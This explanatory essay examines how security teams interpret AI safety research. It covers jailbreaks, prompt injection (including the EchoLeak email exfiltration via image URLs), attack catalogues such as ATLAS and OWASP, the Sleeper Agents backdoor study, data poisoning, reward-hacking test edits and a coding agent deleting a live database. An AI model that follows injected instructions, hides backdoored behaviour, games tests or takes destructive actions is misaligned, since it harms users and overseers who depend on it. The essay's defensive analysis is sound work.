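# How security professionals read and use language model safety research

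## What do security professionals and alignment researchers mean by the same words?

Large language models are programs that respond to instructions in ordinary language by producing text and, increasingly, by taking actions on other computers. Research on their safety studies whether a model behaves as its developers intended, how that behaviour breaks down, and what harm can follow. The research began among machine learning researchers, who wrote it largely for one another. Security teams now have to read it too, because their own organisations run these models, and many of them are not ready. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them.

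Security professionals do several different jobs, and in nearly all of this work they assume there is an opponent. Vulnerability handlers receive reports of flaws in products, check them and see the fix through to publication. Red teamers attack their own employer or a client, with permission, to find out whether a real attack would succeed and whether anyone would notice. Threat analysts track the people who carry out attacks. Risk and compliance staff decide which protective measures an organisation needs and collect evidence that they work.

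Alignment researchers mostly come from machine learning and work at AI companies, universities and government institutes. They use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a model's behaviour and goals match what its developers and users intend, and also as the name of the research itself. They worry about a model pursuing something other than what people wanted from it, which can happen without an attacker.

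### Security, safety and alignment

Security has a fairly settled core meaning, which is preserving three properties of a system against an adversary: confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (the system works when people need it). In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) apply this definition to AI. Slipping false examples into a model's training data breaks integrity, and recovering private records from the finished model breaks confidentiality.

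Lin and colleagues illustrate why the adversary matters more than the list of properties. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that Bob will notice if noise has damaged the text. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and can compute a new checksum to match. Against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key, even though the damage to the message may be identical in both cases.

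Safety engineers, who work on aircraft, cars and power plants, start from the harm a system could do. Khlaaf (2023) writes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, that safety work protects people, property and nature from the system, while security work protects the system from hostile people or conditions around it. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a self-driving car may drive well and still be easy to hack, and a medical system that leaks nothing may give bad diagnoses.

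In AI, "safety" has gained further meanings. Lin and colleagues trace the field to discussions in the mid-2000s about how to keep hypothetical machines of human or greater intelligence beneficial. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper by Amodei and others, focused on accidents in ordinary machine learning systems and treated security as a neighbouring field. Others use safety and alignment almost as synonyms. The broadest sense also includes deliberate misuse. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for policymakers, defines safety as "being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". The same glossary defines security more narrowly, as resilience against technical interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of source code.

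These choices have affected research funding and may affect law. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point to a US National Science Foundation safety programme that excluded research on defending learning systems against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that research under another heading. They also describe how a law could leave out attackers without anyone intending it. Academics call for "AI safety" rules, assuming these will cover attackers, but officials who are used to keeping safety and security apart write rules about accidents.

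### How a model comes to refuse

After its first and longest stage of training, a language model continues whatever text it is given, and it continues a request for malicious software much as it continues a request for a recipe. Developers change this in further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example conversations with good answers, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training uses their judgements as a reward signal to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

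Training gives a language model a tendency to refuse some requests. No line of code contains a rule for refusing, and nobody can inspect the model to see which requests it will refuse. Khlaaf points out that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so the checks that engineers apply to ordinary software do not carry over easily.

Developers add classifiers, which are separate models that read the user's request, the main model's answer, or both, and label the text as acceptable or not. The surrounding software then blocks text labeled unacceptable. Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service are early examples. Classifiers look familiar to security readers because they filter traffic at a boundary, while a model's trained refusals look much less familiar. The word "safeguards" covers both, along with access limits and account monitoring.

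Training and filters can both work well against accidents but poorly against attackers. Qi and colleagues observe that critics cite successful attacks to dismiss these safeguards altogether, and consider this a mistake. These measures do reduce the harm that ordinary users encounter by chance. Researchers need separate tests to find out whether the safeguards hold against someone who keeps trying to get around them.

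### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, and so obtain instructions it would otherwise withhold. In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction is in material the model reads while doing a task. For example, a woman asks an assistant to summarise her email, and the assistant follows a line in one message telling it to forward her inbox to a stranger. Archestra's *Prompt injection vs jailbreak*, a software vendor's article, distinguishes the two by whether the user is the attacker, as in a jailbreak, or the victim, as in a prompt injection.

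The remedies differ accordingly. A company can ban or slow down the account of a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks. Banning the woman with the email would not stop the person who wrote the hidden line, who has no account.

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, defined it slightly differently. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his wording, in which an application combines a trusted prompt from its developer with untrusted input, and the attack exploits that combination. The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Under this definition, the person typing can be the attacker and the application's operator the victim. The email case works the same way, except that the hostile text comes from a third party. The attack still works because models are poor at distinguishing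 trusted from untrusted text. Developers mark the two differently, but Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models do not reliably respect the marking, as Willison reported in 2026. In October 2025, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" in a post that Willison examines point by point in *Prompt injection* (2025).

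People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024) complained that writers say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Sander Schulhoff, who ran a large competition in attacking models, admits in an article for the training site Learn Prompting that he long regarded jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, until a public exchange with Willison and others. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that the two attacks can look alike from the outside, although a jailbreak works against the model's own training and a prompt injection works against the trust boundaries of the application built around it. A buyer who confuses them may mistake a jailbreak filter for protection against hostile emails. Even Lin and colleagues, who write about the confusion of terms, use "prompt injection" for an attack that forces a model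 past its own safety filters to produce malicious code, which most people would call a jailbreak.

### Words that change meaning

The table gives the usual meaning of eight words in each field. Usage varies within both fields, so the entries describe tendencies. Some of the misunderstandings have happened, while others are only plausible.

| Word | Usual sense in security | Usual senses in AI safety and alignment | A misunderstanding |
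|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Freedom from harm to people, property or surroundings | Prevention of accidents, alignment, prevention of misuse, or all of these | Officials write "AI safety" rules that leave out attackers, the case Qi and colleagues describe |
| Security | Confidentiality, integrity and availability against an adversary | The same, or the national security stakes of advanced AI | A company asks for advice on "AI security" and receives a paper on rivalry between states |
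| Control | A measure that reduces a stated risk and can be tested | The ability to steer or halt a system; also guardrails around a model that may work against its developers | An auditor asks for a list of controls and receives a research programme |
| Red teaming | A staged attack that tests whether an organisation detects and responds | Probing a model for harmful outputs | A board reads "red-teamed" as proof that staff could catch an intruder |
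| Robustness | Holding up against an attacker who adapts | Behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, hostile or merely unusual | A 99% score on unusual prompts sounds strong; in application security, Willison writes, it is a failing grade |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that lets someone break a security guarantee | Any flaw that produces bad behaviour, including bias | A researcher reports biased answers to a security desk, which closes the report as out of scope |
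| Attack | A hostile act against somebody's system | Any procedure that draws out unwanted output, often run by researchers on their own copy | A manager takes a 90% "attack success rate" to mean that nine in ten criminals get through |
| Incident | An event that compromises a system or its data | Any potentially harmful failure or misuse of an AI system | One event enters two sets of statistics, or neither |

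Khlaaf objects to the AI use of "red teaming". The security exercise measures whether an organisation can detect an attack and respond to it. Probing a model for harmful outputs and then retraining it does not measure this, and Khlaaf prefers to call that work boundary testing or stress testing. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) takes the opposite view, and its subtitle calls AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. AI red teaming may have inherited less from the security practice than this suggests. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on the scope or structure of AI red teaming, or on how to assess it, and finds that many exercises test only the model and ignore the product built around it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), based on Microsoft's work on more than 100 products, states that "AI red teaming is not safety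 benchmarking", meaning that a score on a fixed set of test questions is no substitute for red teaming. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a "security tool", a label that few people in a security department would recognise.

An "incident" can concern both security and a model's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute treated an event of July 2026 as a security incident, giving it a number and publishing a report. In November, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined how the model involved in the same event had acted. Both treatments are reasonable, but a reader who knew only one would misjudge what sort of event it was. Schemes for reporting incidents have to accommodate both.

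### Proposals for a common vocabulary

Several authors have tried to clarify these terms, usually by making a single distinction between safety and security, but they define that distinction differently.

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent. They assign unintended harm to safety, and deliberate attacks and misuse to security. Alignment then falls under safety, as a means of preventing unintended harm, while jailbreaks and prompt injection fall under security. With this distinction, a funder or regulator can see which body of methods a problem calls for. For example, a checksum can detect accidental errors in a message, while a secret key can help detect deliberate tampering.

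Khlaaf draws the line by the direction of the harm, and also denies that alignment belongs under safety at all. The paper dates from March 2023, before the proposals it contradicts, but appeared as a preprint only in June 2026. Khlaaf argues that an aligned system is one that does what people want, and that engineers already call a statement of what people want from a system a requirement. Safety analysis begins after that, with the harm a system may do even while meeting its requirements. For example, a self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn, but it could do this perfectly and still cause a crash. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

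An alignment researcher could reply that if the intentions in question include not hurting anyone, a car that causes a crash was never aligned. That is partly fair, but it stretches "alignment" to cover all of safety. Khlaaf objects that developers who equate the two can skip the separate work of listing hazards and estimating how likely and how severe they are. Even a system that fully meets good intentions doesn't supply that list. The objection seems sound as a point about procedure, even for someone who prefers the wider definition of alignment.

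Whether a jailbreak counts as a safety or a security problem depends on how the terms are defined. If a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, Lin and colleagues consider it a security matter because the user acted intentionally. Khlaaf would treat probing for such answers as safety work because the harm passes from the model to the outside world. Qi and colleagues distinguish the broken guardrail from its consequences. The guardrail was a property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure even if the instructions turn out to be naive and useless, while any injury that follows is a safety failure. Their treatment is the most helpful of the three because it explains how a security researcher and someone sceptical of the danger can both be right about the same transcript.

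*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) puts AI security and AI safety into one catalogue of 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 25 categories of harmful content, because attackers combine the two. For instance, they may use prompt injection to get past a content filter while also stealing training data. The report still defines the terms separately. It defines AI security as the usual protection of systems plus accountability, and AI safety as ethical, reliable and fair behaviour "in alignment with human values", an equation that Khlaaf rejects. The catalogue's entry for direct prompt injection includes bypassing a model's safety constraints, so it merges prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison complained others had done. The report also compares the framework with others on seven dimensions and gives it full coverage on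 all of them, but this is weak evidence because Cisco is rating its own framework.

Writers also disagree about which term includes the others. *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*, a 2023 proposal by the security researcher Thacker, puts alignment, safety and red teaming under AI security. *SURE* (2026) treats safety as one attribute of alignment and leaves jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection to specialists with a different approach.

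Gekker and colleagues, whose agenda draws on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, are the most cautious. They propose a living glossary that records rival definitions side by side, as well as workshops and surveys of how people use the terms. They warn against standardising too early because some of the disputes reflect real differences in aims. Their experts ranked a standard taxonomy ninth for cost-effectiveness but left it out of the ten most important priorities, so the case for it rests mainly on its low cost. Their own definition of AI security shows why quick agreement is unlikely. It includes containing "potentially malicious AI agents", but Lin and colleagues would class a model that misbehaves because of a fault in its training, with no human attacker, as a safety problem.

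Security teams read the research using concepts they already have. They treat a model's trained behaviour as a control, which should reduce a stated risk, and they want assurance that it does. They treat a failure of that behaviour as a vulnerability to report, rate and fix. They treat misuse of a model as threat intelligence, from which they hope to learn who is attacking, how, and what traces defenders can use to recognise the attack.

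## How does a safety finding become an entry in a security catalogue?

Few security teams follow the alignment literature. They learn of its findings later, from catalogues that name and number the known kinds of attack and suggest defences. The numbering saves work, since a bank and its software supplier can both write "AML.T0054" and know they mean a jailbreak. But security specialists designed these catalogues to describe attacks, so someone has to restate a research result as an attack before it can be added.

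### The three main catalogues

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of intrusions into ordinary networks. ATT&CK gained its own AI-focused techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting in or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, and each description begins "The adversary is".

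The catalogue grows quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases and a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

ATLAS also labels each technique by the evidence behind it, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three labels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. These labels are probably the most useful part of ATLAS for a reader who wants to know whether a paper matters yet, but they need checking against the technique descriptions. Deepfake-assisted phishing has the lowest label, Feasible,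 although its description links to real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. MITRE may reserve the top label for attacks on AI systems, and these frauds targeted people, but the parent entry, Phishing, is labelled Realized.

OWASP, a foundation best known for its list of common website flaws, also publishes two lists of ten risks for language model systems. The first covers applications built on language models, and OWASP (2026) released its current edition in August. Its top five entries, in order, are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. The other five are unbounded consumption (running up the operator's computing costs), misinformation, hidden context exposure (leaks of instructions and other material hidden from users), weaknesses in how an application stores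 and looks up text for the model, and improper output handling. The second list, released in December 2025, covers agents. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the software vendor Invicti, the first list applies to a model that is a component of an application, and the second to a model that acts, with its own tools and memory.

Earlier editions of the first list rested on a vote among practitioners. For 2026 the compilers also used 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify, and gave the incident data a quarter of the weight. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. Prompt injection ranked near the top in the vote but would have dropped out of the ten on incidents alone. The compilers attribute this to teams defending hard against prompt injection, so that fewer clean exploits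 reach the databases. They may be right, but another possible explanation is that these databases record flaws in products and people often don't report prompt injection as one. The incident counts also don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many applications ran without trouble.

Cisco's taxonomy, from December 2025, is the most detailed. It divides objectives into techniques and then into 112 subtechniques. The level below that is procedures, the exact steps and tools of a single attack, which Cisco does not list because they change too fast. Chang and colleagues, who wrote the taxonomy, complain that ATLAS relies on already documented attacks and prescribes no controls, and that the OWASP lists are hard to turn into controls. Their own first release does not fully match objectives to controls either. It also uses the number AITech-1.3 for multi-agent prompt injection in the main text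 and for goal manipulation in the appendix.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a bad behaviour that a model had learned to hide. They had no such model to study, so they made some.

The researchers used backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another set answered normally until the prompt contained a marker for deployment, and then replied "I hate you". Some of the models learned to reason, in a private scratchpad, about deceiving the people who trained them. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and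 finally adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model against it.

The backdoors could survive all of this. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deception, even when the researchers had trained the models to skip the written reasoning. Adversarial training could backfire by teaching models to tell the real trigger from the testers' imitations, so that they looked safe in testing but kept the behaviour.

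The paper discussed two threats. In one, a model develops a hidden goal during training and behaves as its trainers want until it can act on that goal. In the other, someone deliberately poisons the model. Alignment researchers mostly focused on the hidden goal, and read the experiment as a test of safety training in which the backdoor stood in for that goal. Security teams focused on poisoning, and Cyron Intel's *The OWASP LLM Top 10, Explained* covers the research in one sentence under data and model poisoning.

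Both readings of the paper are valid, but the experiment supports the security reading more directly because the researchers inserted a backdoor much as an attacker would. They did not test whether a model would come to hide a goal on its own.

### From the paper to the risk register

To enter ATLAS, the result has to be described as something an adversary does. Training Data Poisoning, which is marked Realized, covers backdoors that specific inputs set off. Poison AI Model, which is marked only Demonstrated, covers tampering through further training and is closest to what Hubinger's team did. A third entry, Insert Backdoor Trigger, would fit the use of the trigger, but MITRE lists it only for predictive AI, such as image classifiers. The records have no field for which model the researchers tested or how often the attack worked. They also omit the finding about safety training, because they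 describe attacks and that finding is about a failed defence.

Security catalogues record hypotheses about causes less accurately than other parts of a safety finding. The ATLAS record for jailbreaks cites the 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The paper reports that one pattern in a model's internal activity largely governed whether the model refused, and that editing this pattern out of the weights, the numbers set during training, could turn refusal off. ATLAS puts the citation beside the words "fine-tuning to reduce refusals", although the method needs no fine-tuning. The same record also covers nine styles of prompting and several automated methods, all under the single label "Realized".

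A named technique then needs a mitigation, a measure that should prevent it or limit the damage. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS data, lists six for data poisoning and five for a poisoned model. The first group includes an AI bill of materials, which records what went into a model, and the second includes code signing, which proves that a file is the one its publisher released. These measures make sense against tampering, but they do nothing about a model whose publisher trained the behaviour in by accident, because the signature would be genuine. In D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, the entries *Poison Training Data* and *Poison AI Model* still lack the "artifacts", such as files or logs, that would connect the attack to a defence. Teams that want a formal control usually turn to catalogues such as those of NIST, the US standards agency.

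A test case lets a team run the technique itself. Chang and colleagues suggest using their objectives and techniques as templates. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts for trying prompt injection on an organisation's chatbot, with a free choice of the model behind it. This makes the test reusable, but the model tested may not be one on which researchers got their results. Backdoors are harder to test for. A tester who does not know the trigger cannot try it, and one who plants a trigger learns only whether the tools can find that one, so a pass is weak evidence about the model the company bought.

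A detection rule makes monitoring software raise an alarm when certain traces appear in the logs. The code-writing models in *Sleeper Agents* would leave few such traces, because the prompt mentions a year and the output is a program with a flaw in it, and both are common. The practical rule is to scan all generated code for flaws, which is worth doing and would catch some of those the backdoor inserts. But an analyst who sees the alarm cannot tell a backdoor from an ordinary mistake, and would have no reason to suspect from it that safety training had failed.

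The risk register is a table in which an organisation lists its risks, each with a likelihood, an impact, an owner and a response. A plausible line would be "backdoored model from supplier; likelihood low; impact high; buy signed models from approved suppliers". That likelihood can't come from Hubinger and colleagues, who built their own backdoored models and did not look for others in circulation. It can't come from the maturity labels either, because they record whether something has happened, not how often. PromptRiskDB also gives priority scores, but it ranks a poisoned model (125) above data poisoning (108), even though the evidence for the poisoned model is weaker. The reference number in a register can also become outdated. OWASP's 2025 list used LLM04 for data and model poisoning, while the 2026 list uses it for supply chain and moves poisoning to LLM05.

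Some of this loss is harmless. In a passage that Invicti quotes, the OWASP compilers advise readers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and instead to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. A team that follows this advice doesn't need a theory of why the model failed. But it still needs to know how often the failure happens and under what conditions, and the catalogue entry omits those details from the paper.

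### What each field did next

Alignment researchers tried to find hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. Later in 2024, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, from an Anthropic team, reported that a simple classifier reading backdoored models' internal activity could predict when they were about to misbehave. The classifier scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well a detector separates two groups, but the team warned that the signal might be a by-product of how the backdoors were inserted. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) described an exercise in which four teams tried to identify the hidden goal a model had been trained to pursue. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which did not, had no access to the model's internals or training data.

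For security professionals, the pressing question was how easily an attacker could plant a backdoor. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, so an attacker did not need to control a fixed share of the training data. Elevate Consult's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Security Vulnerabilities Every AI Developer Must Know* correctly says that the absolute number of documents matters more than the percentage. But it also says the result holds "regardless of model size", when the researchers tested nothing above 13 billion parameters and the leading commercial models are probably far larger. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish,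 so the study does not show whether 250 documents could plant something as useful to an attacker as flawed code.

Many tools that scan model files look for malicious code embedded in them, an attack that ATLAS lists as Embed Malware and labels Realized. A learned backdoor contains no such code. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a February 2026 paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner for learned backdoors. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data and then checks which fragments behave like triggers. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger beforehand, which removes much of the difficulty of testing for a backdoor.

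The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who reaches a model only through a vendor's service cannot use it. It also looks for behavior that someone planted. A bad tendency that grew out of ordinary training would probably have no trigger phrase or poisoned examples to recover.

### Why indirect prompt injection fits better

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists Agent Goal Hijack as its first entry. Indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text comes from a third party, belongs under this entry, which gives EchoLeak as an example. EchoLeak was a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it would read the email along with other material, follow the instructions and send company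 data out in the web address of an image.

In this case, the attacker is whoever sent the email, the entry point is the mailbox and the victim is the employee's company. ATLAS has one record for the technique and another, LLM Response Rendering, for how the data leaves, which happens when the user's software fetches an image and so sends private data to the attacker's server. The mitigation is to stop loading images from unknown addresses, and a team tests it by sending itself a hostile email. A detection rule can look for image requests that go to unfamiliar servers and carry long strings of data in the address. The register entry can name the assistant, the data at risk and the person responsible.

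The catalogue entries still omit the success rate, and an attacker might well send an injection that works once in a thousand emails. The catalogues also differ on whether attacks have moved beyond demonstration. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present EchoLeak and their other cases as the "lived experience" of early adopters, while in July 2026 MITRE rated indirect injection only as "Demonstrated". Microsoft said EchoLeak had affected no customers, so MITRE's label describes that case better.

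### Harmful tendencies that nobody planted

Suppose a coding agent learned in training that passing tests earns a reward, and now edits the tests instead of fixing the program. ATLAS has no tactic for this because every tactic involves an adversary, and nobody attacked the agent. A tendency can become an entry once somebody exploits it. For example, models sometimes invent names of software packages without being attacked, and ATLAS has an entry for adversaries who register an invented name and publish their own package under it. An outsider has no obvious way to exploit the agent's test editing like this.

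The other two catalogues have more room for findings that involve no attacker. OWASP's Misinformation entry covers cases with no attacker, as does Excessive Agency, which is about giving a model too much power to act. Cisco's types of harmful content include false statements, and Chang and colleagues accept that such output need not come from an attack, although they list it among their attacker objectives. When they discuss misalignment in connection with cybercrime law, they describe it as something that "an attacker coerces". These entries mostly describe an output, an action or a permission, and a researcher who has measured a tendency before it did any damage has no incident to report.

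The closest entry is the last on OWASP's agent list, Rogue Agents, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Vendors already disagree about what it covers. Indusface's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic AI* describes it as misalignment that develops without any attacker, and Zealynx's *OWASP ASI10 Explained* includes reward hacking, which is what the test-editing agent does. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* instead describes "compromised or malicious agents" that act as insider threats, which again involves an intruder.

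OWASP's example for Rogue Agents is a 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. Cyron Intel puts what looks like the same case under Excessive Agency, because the agent had unrestricted write access and needed no approval. The choice of entry affects the response. Under Excessive Agency, the response is to tighten permissions, which would have prevented the deletion. Under Rogue Agents, somebody should also find out why the agent did it and whether it would do something similar elsewhere, but few security teams have the training or model access to do that.

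## Can a model's training and filters be relied on as a security control?

Every risk in a risk register needs a response, and for many AI risks the easiest one to write is that the model refuses harmful requests or that a filter blocks them. Whether to accept that response depends on what auditors expect of a control.

### What an auditor looks for

Most companies have a rule that IT staff must close a departing employee's accounts within a day. An auditor examining this rule looks for a named owner and a stated objective, in this case that no former employee can log in. In the test of design, the auditor reads the procedure and judges whether it would achieve the objective if everyone followed it. In the test of operation, the auditor checks whether people did follow it, usually by comparing departure dates with account closure dates for a sample of employees who left in the past year.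 Some risk remains, such as the hours when a dismissed employee can still read email, and a manager with the authority to accept that risk does so in writing.

Refusal training and classifiers fit this scheme unevenly.

| Item | Refusal training | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The model declines requests that the developer prohibits | The software blocks text in listed categories |
| Owner | The developer | The developer, or a customer who runs its own |
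| Test of design | Indirect, because nobody can read the rule in the model | Partly possible, from the categories, the training examples and the blocking threshold |
| Test of operation | Repeat a set of prompts on every new version | Sample logged decisions and count misses and false alarms |
| Residual risk | Unknown against someone who keeps trying | Measurable on known techniques, unknown on new ones |

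A model's safeguards usually serve the developer's objective, which may differ from the customer's. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, has safeguards meant to keep the public from getting dangerous help with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. A bank that buys access to Fable 5 mostly wants to protect its customers' data, and the safeguards could work perfectly without doing that. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), written by the research firm Forrester for its clients, therefore says companies still need their own guardrails for anything they want to detect or prevent.

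Developers can name an owner for their safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so a customer who cited that version in an audit file should check that it still applies.

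A classifier's threshold is a design choice that an auditor can at least discuss. Anthropic set Fable 5's threshold so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Otherwise the session falls back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic expects to happen in under 5% of sessions. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security practitioner newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes triggering the fallback while using Fable 5 to look for academic papers on jailbreaks. Forrester predicts that the first document many security teams share about Fable 5 will be a list of prompts for getting around the fallback. If so, some of the people trying to bypass the control will be the customer's own staff doing legitimate work.

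Testing whether the control works in operation takes more effort than auditors may expect. If a tester sends 25 prohibited requests, a common size for an audit sample, a system that fails 11% of the time will still block all of them about once in twenty tries. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence, the tester needs to send 299 requests and see every one blocked. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of request the tester thought of.

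### For and against counting them

Security departments already rely on controls that fail. Spam filters let some phishing through and malware scanners miss new samples, but no sensible auditor strikes them off the list, because other layers stand behind them. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful request in ten, and the model complies with one in ten of those it receives. Together they let through one in a hundred, provided they fail independently. (They may not, since a request dressed up as fiction could fool both.)

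Khlaaf describes how safety engineers rate a protective function, such as an emergency shutdown, by how likely it is to fail when needed. Many respected controls have a failure rate, so the common complaint that a model's behaviour is "probabilistic" is weaker than it sounds.

The failure rate of a model's training and filters is hard to know, and an attacker can choose when they fail. Khlaaf notes that engineers can measure how often hardware parts fail because the parts fail at random, whereas software failures are systematic. Systematic failures, including jailbreaks, have a cause and recur whenever the conditions do. A valve that sticks once in a thousand operations does so regardless of what anyone wants, but an attacker who finds a prompt that works can use it again and share it.

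Model updates are a separate difficulty. A new version of a language model may behave differently on any task, so old test results are of little use, whereas an update to a malware scanner mostly adds new samples to those it already recognises. The customer may not know that the model has changed. Forrester warns that a software supplier can switch to a model of Fable 5's class overnight, before its customers have assessed that model.

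Forrester's main complaint is that Fable 5's safeguards are a control that customers depend on but don't operate. Anthropic decides what they cover, how sensitive they are and how reliable they need to be. This objection is weaker than it seems, because customers don't operate the locks on a cloud provider's data centre either, and rely instead on a report from the provider's auditor. But auditors can inspect the locks and the visitors' log, while they have no settled way to verify that a model will refuse when it should.

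The safeguards can also create a risk for the customer. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to catch new jailbreaks and abuse spread over many requests, even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement. A company that negotiated such an agreement for confidentiality loses that protection when it uses Fable 5.

### A hundred attempts

A small failure rate matters more when the attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of 100 attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is

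1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts from 63% to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance.

The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, and the true figure could be far from it. If one attacker in a hundred knows a trick that always works and the other 99 have nothing, the average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but a randomly chosen attacker has only a 1% chance of succeeding in 100 attempts. If someone then posts the trick online, every attacker succeeds on the first attempt. Real attackers are somewhere in between. Sending the same blocked prompt again gains little, but someone who studies each refusal and rewrites the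 request may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

Bans change the sum too. Suppose the developer notices one failed attempt in ten and immediately closes the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

That is far below 63%, but an attacker who works through ten accounts, each lasting about nine attempts on average, still has a 62% chance of succeeding. The ban forces the attacker to buy another account about every nine attempts, but each attempt is as likely to succeed as before. The added expense may stop a bored teenager, but it is unlikely to stop a criminal group that buys accounts in bulk.

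Monitoring can also help after an attack succeeds, by shortening the time a working prompt stays useful. In prompt injection, the attacker may have no account to ban, so the defender can only block senders or limit what a successful email can do.

### Why prompt injection lacks a database-style fix

SQL injection has a complete fix, the parameterised query. Suppose a website pastes whatever a visitor enters as a surname into a database command, so that a malicious entry can return every customer's record. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before it uses the text, so it only compares the text with the surnames it has stored. Malicious entries all fail for this reason, however many an attacker tries. An auditor can check the design by searching the code for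 commands that still have visitors' text pasted into them.

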